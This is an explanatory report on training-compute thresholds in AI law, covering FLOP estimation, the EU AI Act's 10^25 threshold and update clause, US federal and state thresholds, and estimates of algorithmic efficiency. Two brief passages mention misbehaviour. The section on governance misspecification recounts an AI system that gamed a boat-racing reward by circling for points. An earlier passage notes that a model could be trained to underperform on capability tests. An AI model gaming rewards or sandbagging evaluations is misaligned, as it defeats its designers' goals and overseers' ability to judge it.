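# Static versus ratcheting compute thresholds in AI regulation

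## What a training-compute threshold measures and why regulators use one

A training-compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A developer who exceeds it takes on duties that other developers do not have or, under some proposals, breaks a prohibition. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one at 10^26. Both numbers are fixed, but training methods and computer chips keep improving, so a fixed threshold covers different models and developers over time. People who favour compute thresholds disagree about how regulators should respond.

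### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model, which involves repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters (the numerical values that determine its output) in response to data. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each one is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP/s, sometimes written FLOPS, is a measure of speed, the number of operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to how fast it can go.

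*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) converts a chip's speed into total operations. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at that speed totals 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take one chip about a thousand years, or 53,000 chips a week.

Developers can estimate the total in two ways. One starts from the design of the model and the amount of text it learns from, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For an ordinary large language model the rule of thumb is:

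training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, explains the factor of six in *Estimation*, its guide to estimating compute. For each token, the forward pass through the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of the network for any one token, so only the active parameters count. In an example from the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

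The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or the network. Epoch AI puts it at 30 to 50% for large training runs. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 that took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s, each with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. With 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Assuming 50% would have given 1.35 × 10^22, so an outsider's estimate can easily be off by a factor of about 1.7.

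*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods of estimating training compute differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts any method that a provider believes accurate to within 30%. The thresholds in current use are a factor of ten apart, and errors of this size change a model's classification only if it is close to one of them. Meta's Llama 3 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold and below the American one on any reasonable estimate.

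Deciding which operations to include is harder. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. They point out that later fine-tuning usually adds around 1%, and that many companies may fine-tune the same model and would each have to measure again. The AI Act instead counts cumulative compute, which the Commission generally interprets as all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private examples by machine and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes compute for safety tests and failed experiments. The choice made little difference when legislators drafted the Act, because pre-training was then 90 to 99% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but developers have since come to rely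 much more on the later stages.

### Scaling laws

Regulators are interested in compute because of scaling laws, the relationships researchers have observed between the resources used to train a model and the size of its errors. The usual measure of error is the loss, which for a language model reflects how badly it predicts the next token of a text. As developers increase training compute, and with it the number of parameters and the amount of data, the loss falls along a fairly smooth curve, so they can forecast the loss of a large model from the results of smaller ones. Models with a lower loss also tend to do better at practical tasks such as examinations and programming, which is what people usually mean by capability.

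The relationship between loss and capability is much less regular than the one between compute and loss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. They may well be right, but many of the outcomes that matter to a regulator are also all-or-nothing, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute can be used to forecast average performance over many tasks but is a poor guide to performance on any single one. A regulator worried about one ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, therefore learns less from the FLOP count than the smooth curves suggest.

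### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using compute anyway. They argue that other measures are more closely tied to the danger, but none is as easy to apply early, when a regulator has to decide which few models deserve attention.

Much of the argument for compute thresholds is that developers can state a training run's approximate compute before it begins. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so developers plan it carefully. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that they often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes only after release. A duty that depends on compute can therefore start earlier, such as a requirement to protect the model from theft during training.

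Compute is also easy to measure, because developers already have the figures used in both formulas, and a compute threshold is fairly hard to evade. To stay below a capability limit, a company might train its model to do badly on the relevant test while keeping the ability. If it cuts training compute to stay below a compute threshold and doesn't change its methods, it gets a weaker model, as the regulator intended.

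Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can check the figure. Cloud companies could confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds, however, that existing regimes rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of confirming them or finding undeclared runs.

Another reason to use training compute is that it rises with cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run cost about $7 million in 2024 for 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26. A threshold that high excludes university groups and most start-ups, and the companies above it can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler say their estimate is low, and it covers only the final run. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the cost of developing GPT-4 at much more than $100 million,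 although its training took only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

All of this would matter little if compute did not track risk, and Heim and Koessler are cautious about how well it does. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. They call compute a "very crude proxy" and acknowledge that this is the most disputed part of their case. Sara Hooker, in a 2024 critique that they answer, questions whether compute indicates risk at all and warns that thresholds may soon be obsolete.

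Heim and Koessler respond by limiting what a threshold may do. A crude measure should trigger duties that cost little and are easy to reverse, such as notifying the government, testing the model and assessing its risks. The test results, not the FLOP count, should then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. Some precautions can apply from the start if the developer may drop them once they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler compare this to American pollution control, where contamination above a set level triggers a full risk assessment but does not by itself determine the remedy. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly treats compute as a useful stand-in until capability-based measures mature. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute as a way to screen models at the training stage but finds that no existing threshold covers the compute a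 model uses to answer users after training.

### Reporting triggers and bans

Some proposals would use a compute threshold to ban training, not only to start an inquiry. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set numerical thresholds. All four would ban training above a limit that ranges from 10^24 FLOP in the strictest proposal to 10^27 FLOP in the two most permissive. Three also set a lower threshold, at one-hundredth of the limit, above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring. The gap fits Heim and Koessler's general principle that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds.

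A mistaken reporting requirement does less harm than a mistaken ban and is easier to discover. If a reporting threshold covers a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests and paperwork and the regulator loses some staff time, but the tests can reveal the error. The AI Act lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. If a ban covers the same model, society loses whatever good the model would have done, and nobody discovers the error because nobody builds the model.

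Missing a dangerous model also has different consequences under a reporting rule and a ban. A dangerous model below a reporting threshold may reach the public without the required tests, but regulators can have another way to reach it, as the Commission does through its power to designate individual models. Those who propose bans fear harm that no later decision could undo, so missing a dangerous model may be the only mistake that matters to them. Their best reason for using compute is that a ban on building a model has to apply before the model exists, when there is nothing to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes pausing development at compute thresholds, relies on this argument but concedes that better training methods would soon make any fixed number out of date.

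*Small models, big threats* (2026) estimated the computing that several harmful campaigns would need if the attackers used small AI models, and compared it with the computing used in ordinary business and academic work. A ban with a threshold low enough to stop the attacks would also disrupt much of the legitimate work. A reporting duty at the same threshold would leave that work legal, but the regulator would receive far more notices than it could read.

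### Algorithmic efficiency and hardware price-performance

Two kinds of technical progress change the effect of a fixed threshold. Algorithmic efficiency improves when researchers find model designs and training methods that reach a given level of performance with less training compute. Hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, improves when manufacturers make better or cheaper chips. Discussions of thresholds often conflate the two because both make AI cheaper.

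A hypothetical model with some worrying ability takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which costs about $14 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. If chips become four times as cheap per operation, the cost falls to $3.5 million. The model still takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP and stays above the European threshold, but more companies can afford to train it, so the regulator has more of them to supervise. If training methods instead become four times as efficient, the cost also falls to $3.5 million, but the model now takes only 5 × 10^24 FLOP and falls below the threshold. A developer who still uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP gets a more capable model than before, so crossing the threshold no longer indicates the same level of capability.

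Heim and Koessler draw different conclusions from algorithmic progress and from cheaper chips. Lowering a threshold at the pace of algorithmic progress would keep it at a constant level of capability. They treat that pace as a maximum, because society may learn to cope with abilities that once looked dangerous, and the threshold could then fall more slowly or even rise. Cheaper chips increase the number of regulated developers without making a model trained with a given amount of compute more dangerous. That can be a reason to raise the threshold, although a regulator who does so accepts more risk in exchange for less work. But algorithmic progress also lets start-ups and university laboratories train models that only large companies could train before, and a threshold lowered to keep pace will cover them.

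A legislator can leave a compute threshold unchanged, which gives developers a rule they can plan around for years, though what the threshold captures changes over time. Lowering it keeps models with a given capability covered but brings in ever smaller developers. Raising it lets a regulator with limited staff concentrate on the largest runs. Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU move to 10^26 for this reason, but models below the new threshold would lose the automatic scrutiny they had. A legislator can also use a different measure, above all what a model can do in tests, which tracks the danger more closely but requires a trained model and tests that a regulator can trust.

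## The fixed thresholds in European and American law

The drafters of the European and American thresholds expected their numbers to go out of date, and both gave a regulator the power to change them when it chose to. Heim and Koessler contrast this approach with a threshold that a rule adjusts automatically, for example by keeping it at a tenth of the largest training run to date. The European Commission has had the power to update its threshold since 2024, and the US Commerce Department had the same power for almost fifteen months, but neither appears to have used it.

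### How Article 51 works

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a working rule, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images from text, or video from text. Providers must document these models and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Article 51 defines a smaller group, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose providers have much heavier duties.

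The legal test for this group is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to establish, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act also provides for benchmarks and other indicators, but the Commission has to specify them in further legislation. Until it does, only compute can trigger a provider's duty to notify, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission may not specify them for some time. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of a leaked internal note, lists the criteria for systemic risk among the items the Commission had moved down its agenda.

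A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts, so the notice may be due before training ends. The notice must give the compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must still track the total, even after release, because the Commission treats any later training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle.

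Under Article 52(2), the provider can argue in the notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, who can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a ground for exemption, since in its view a model with safeguards still has risks that the provider must keep assessing. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument and end if it agrees, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

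This exception could become more important as the largest models grow. In the Commission's view, the level of ability that counts as "high-impact capabilities" rises as the most advanced models improve. When it assesses a rebuttal, it considers the model's benchmark results and how far its compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore admit that the model matches the best one of 2023 and still argue that it is no longer among the most advanced. If the Commission accepted such arguments, it would in effect raise the threshold one model at a time, though each provider would have to make its own case.

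Lawyers disagree about how much a provider should have to prove. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are not enough for classification, and that a model must also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the EU market and effects that can spread at scale. The Commission instead classifies a model as soon as it has high-impact capabilities and leaves the provider to show that the model is an exception. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the disagreement.

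Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Designation makes a badly placed threshold less serious, but the Commission first has to find out about the model, and developers of models below 10^25 FLOP have no duty to notify it.

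Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. They also lose the open-source exemptions. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, though providers have two more years to comply for models already on the market. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

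### Compute from other models and modifications

Developers often build on existing models, which makes the cumulative total harder to define. A company that merges several models, or starts from the parameters of an existing one, has to add the compute that went into them. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The developer does not have to count the compute used to train the larger model, only the operations that generated the outputs, and not even those if the resulting data is publicly accessible. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, although chips can do low-precision arithmetic much faster.

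In the Commission's view, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The limit is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model. Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so its limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold for a whole model. If the original model has systemic risk and the company cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. When a modification of a model with systemic risk exceeds the limit, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission. The Commission concedes that few modifications may be this large at present.

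The one-third rule seems to leave a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so the second company would not normally count as a provider. The first company never reached 10^25. The Commission could still designate the model if it learned of the model.

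### The European update clause

Article 51(3) instructs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art", considering developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The Commission does this through a delegated act, which requires no new legislation but which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The clause sets no deadline or formula and does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down.

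Heim and Koessler treat the clause's two examples differently, with better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold and cheaper computing as, if anything, a reason to raise it. They suspect that the reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding. They also criticise the clause for leaving out two other factors, better knowledge of which models are dangerous and changes in how well society can cope with them.

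The Act weakens the case for lowering the threshold because it is concerned with the most advanced models of the day. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the Commission may update the threshold so that it continues to single out these models. Heim and Koessler interpret the Act the same way. In 2024 they placed the most advanced models then available at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and inferred that the threshold would need to move as that range moved.

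If all developers adopt a better training method, the leading models improve too, and matching them still takes about as much compute as the leaders used. The threshold should then follow the largest training runs, which have been growing. Algorithmic progress would justify a lower threshold only if some developers could match the leaders with much less compute, for instance by using better methods. Legislators would need a different definition of high-impact capabilities to keep covering every model as capable as one from 2023.

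Most of the public pressure on the Commission has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who often warns about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. In the study commissioned by the Commission, Erben and colleagues recommended using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a particular level of capability, which becomes harder as algorithms improve.

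The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that came into force in July 2026, did not change the 10^25 threshold. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amendments, describes later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online version of the law, includes amendments up to 27 July 2026 and marks the passages that the Omnibus changed. It marks no changes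 in Article 51, which still contains both the 10^25 figure and the update clause. This fits Bertuzzi's earlier report that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its broader reforms. *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 as in force in September, and the Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act changing it by early December.

### Federal thresholds in the United States

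President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set its main threshold at 10^26 operations. Nobody had officially reported a model trained with that much compute by July 2024, so the order was aimed at future models, while the European threshold already covered several existing ones. Companies training or planning to train a model above the American threshold had to tell the government about the training, describe how they protected the model's parameters, and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour. The order did not require red-teaming or particular security measures, but Heim and Koessler expected companies to adopt both to avoid looking irresponsible.

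For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein or DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. ESM3, at 10^24 FLOP, is above this threshold but well below the European one. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the lower number made sense. Researchers know less about how biological models improve with compute, and data quality matters more. Specialised biological tools also need only about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them could affect many developers.

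Both numbers were provisional, since the order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models it covered and to update the definition "as needed on a regular basis". Heim and Koessler thought the Commerce Department should review the thresholds at least every couple of months. In September 2024 the department proposed a reporting rule that kept the 10^26 figure, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

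Earlier that month the department had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule on advanced chips and AI models. Companies would have needed a licence to export the parameters of certain unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted unpublished models less powerful than the best openly available one, so more models would have become exempt automatically as open models improved. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

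### California and New York

Two states have since adopted the 10^26 figure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. Developers of these models must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

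No agency can change the compute threshold in SB 53; the legislature would have to amend the law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must assess whether the law's definitions need updating and make recommendations to the legislature. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them, and whether outsiders could verify it. Training compute does well on both criteria, which may favour keeping some kind of compute threshold.

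An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have given more control to an agency, the state's Government Operations Agency. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the bill, the AI Act and the Biden order as precedents for delegating threshold revisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined this with a cost test and also covered some models distilled from a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. Those reports could draw attention to an outdated threshold but would not themselves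 change it.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told officials to draft legislation that would replace many of those laws with a national standard. The order does not itself invalidate any state law; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

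### How a rule drifts from its purpose

In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock describe a general problem with rules like these, which they call governance misspecification. It occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. They borrow the idea from AI research, where a system can pursue a measurable stand-in for its designer's goal. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded an AI system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

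A proxy can be imperfect without being misspecified. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour stops some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. Winter and Bullock are more concerned with rules whose errors grow until the rules no longer serve their purpose. In 2011 Nevada passed a law that defined driverless cars so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. A 1992 federal law on home recording was too narrow. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives, so a court later held that the law did not apply to music players that copied files from a computer.

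Cheaper chips bring more developers above a compute threshold, while better algorithms let capable models fall below it. Both faults can develop at once, and no single change to the number can correct both. Winter and Bullock note that cheaper chips and better algorithms together cut the cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93% accuracy from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Which fault is worse depends on what the threshold is for. If the European threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, it becomes too broad as ordinary models pass 10^25 FLOP. If a threshold is meant to identify models that could help someone build a weapon, missing a small model that has acquired that ability is the more serious error. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend that legislators write the purpose into the law, so that officials do not treat the proxy as an end in itself. They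 also recommend regular reviews and faster updates, but acknowledge that agencies often treat reviews as a formality and that American agencies must usually consult the public and then wait 30 days before a new rule takes effect.

### Whether regulators use the power to update

The closest precedent in Winter and Bullock's article is the American control on supercomputer exports. The government defined a supercomputer by its speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second, and set the threshold at 195 in 1991. It raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000, more than 400 times the original figure. Computers made abroad had become so fast that the controls mainly hurt American manufacturers. By the late 1990s buyers could also link ordinary machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a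 limit on individual machines no longer achieved much. The government still used the same measure of speed until 2006.

Regulators can also tighten a rule quickly. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified its chips to comply. A year later the department extended the restrictions to the modified chips and waived the usual 30-day wait. This was easier than lowering a training-compute threshold would be, because officials could see a particular company designing products to fit under the limit and had only a few large companies to regulate. Algorithmic progress is gradual and no single company is responsible for it, and a lower threshold would impose duties on smaller developers who had none before.

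A power to update a threshold has therefore not made it ratchet down as training becomes more efficient. Neither the Commission nor the Commerce Department lowered its threshold, and the governments that lobbied the Commission wanted a higher one. The evidence from AI law is still thin, since the American order ended with a change of president and the Commission could not enforce its rules until August 2026. The Commission may also have wanted to give companies some certainty before changing the threshold. But the supercomputer controls lasted for over a decade, and the government repeatedly raised their threshold and never lowered it. A legislature that wants a threshold to fall would probably have to put a schedule or a formula into the law, because Article 51(3) lets the Commission decide when a change is necessary and in which direction.

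## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

A law that lowers a compute threshold on a schedule has to assume how fast training becomes more efficient. Researchers have published many estimates of how much the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year, ranging from about a third to more than 98%.

### The basic formula

Suppose that training a model with some capability takes C0 operations today, and that each year's improvements divide the requirement by g. After t years it takes

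C(t) = C0 / g^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year and g is 3, a developer needs a third of today's compute next year and a ninth the year after. Many researchers instead give a halving time, the number of months T it takes for the requirement to halve. The two are related by g = 2^(12/T), so a halving time of 12 months means a g of 2, and one of 8 months means a g of about 2.8.

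For a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today, the formula gives these requirements:

| Yearly gain (g) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| 5.3 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 10 | 10^24 | 10^22 | 10^20 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, a developer who spends 10^25 FLOP next year will get a result that would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods. Researchers call the 3 × 10^25 figure effective compute. Most estimates of g include gains from better training data as well as better algorithms, since both reduce the compute a developer needs.

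The formula simplifies by treating g as the same every year, for every developer, and for both large and small training runs. The difference in g between large and small runs matters most here, because a falling threshold moves from large runs towards small ones.

### The historical baseline

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 3 a year from 2012 to 2023, and most discussions start from this figure. They collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own tests, and had enough information to use 231 of them. They measured performance by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

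They began with a scaling law that relates a model's loss L to its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no amount of training would remove, and the other letters are constants estimated from data. Ho and colleagues then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with a model's publication date. A 2022 model therefore counts as having more parameters and data than a 2016 model of the same size. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this formula by checking how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit.

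In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That gives a g of 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Their estimates imply that efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while the compute developers actually used grew about a million-fold.

In the conference version of the paper, Ho and colleagues give the same central estimate but a much wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a g between 1.5 and 64. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that existing estimates run from 1.8x to 5.3x a year. These figures match halving times of 14 and 5 months, the rounded ends of the interval in the original paper. The range therefore seems to reflect one study's statistical uncertainty and not the spread of opinion in the field, and later estimates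 fall both below and above it.

Even the wider interval leaves out some sources of error. Developers improved their methods and increased their compute at the same time, so a statistical model can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Ho and colleagues also didn't observe the gain of 22,000 in their data; they extrapolated it from the yearly rate. An older study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown measured progress more directly, by re-implementing published models. It found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less compute. Over seven years that is a g of only 1.7.

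### Faster estimates from recent models

The 2024 study covered only pre-training, and its data stopped in 2023. Studies since then cover newer models and some of the gains from later stages of training, and most find faster progress.

Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, reviewed these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and sorted the methods into two kinds. Some researchers fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, as the 2024 study did. Others pick a level of capability, find the systems that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to the amounts they used.

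MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, uses the line-drawing method on models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI. For each score on a composite index of benchmarks, Scher identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then measured how fast that minimum fell. The median rate across scores was 16x a year, and an average weighted toward the scores Scher considered more informative was about 60x.

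One problem for any such study is that benchmarks soon become so easy that they no longer distinguish good models from one another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. Researchers can then compare a model from 2020 with one from 2025 even if nobody gave them the same test. Three different methods applied to these data gave values for g of 6, 10 and 20.

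The table uses the figures that Epoch AI compiled. Most of the ranges are 95% intervals, but those for MIRI and for Ho's own best guess are 80% intervals.

| Estimate | Training covered | Yearly gain (g) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 2 to 50 |
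| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct observation | Mostly pre-training | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, simple regression | Mostly pre-training | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| MIRI, overall judgement | Mostly pre-training | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess in 2026 | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The line-drawing method is very sensitive to individual models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, a fivefold gain each month would be a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times. That figure is plainly implausible, but less extreme pairs of models can distort an estimate without making it look wrong.

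Statistical models depend on assumptions about how progress works, which may be wrong. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Ho concedes that true growth might be up to nine times slower than the study estimated.

Ho still considers a gain of several times a year likely, partly because individual cases support it. The open model gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but scored much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, which suggests a g of 2 to 5. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that g was about 4.

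### Whether the gains reach small training runs

If Ho's best guess of 10x a year is right, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two designs are not very different. One explanation is that a few improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient, even including the switch to Transformers from LSTMs,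 an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Adding other researchers' estimates for changes they had not tested brought the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, they estimated that switching to Transformers had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed another factor of 3.7, and all the other changes together contributed 2.6. These factors multiply to a gain of about 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1x a year.

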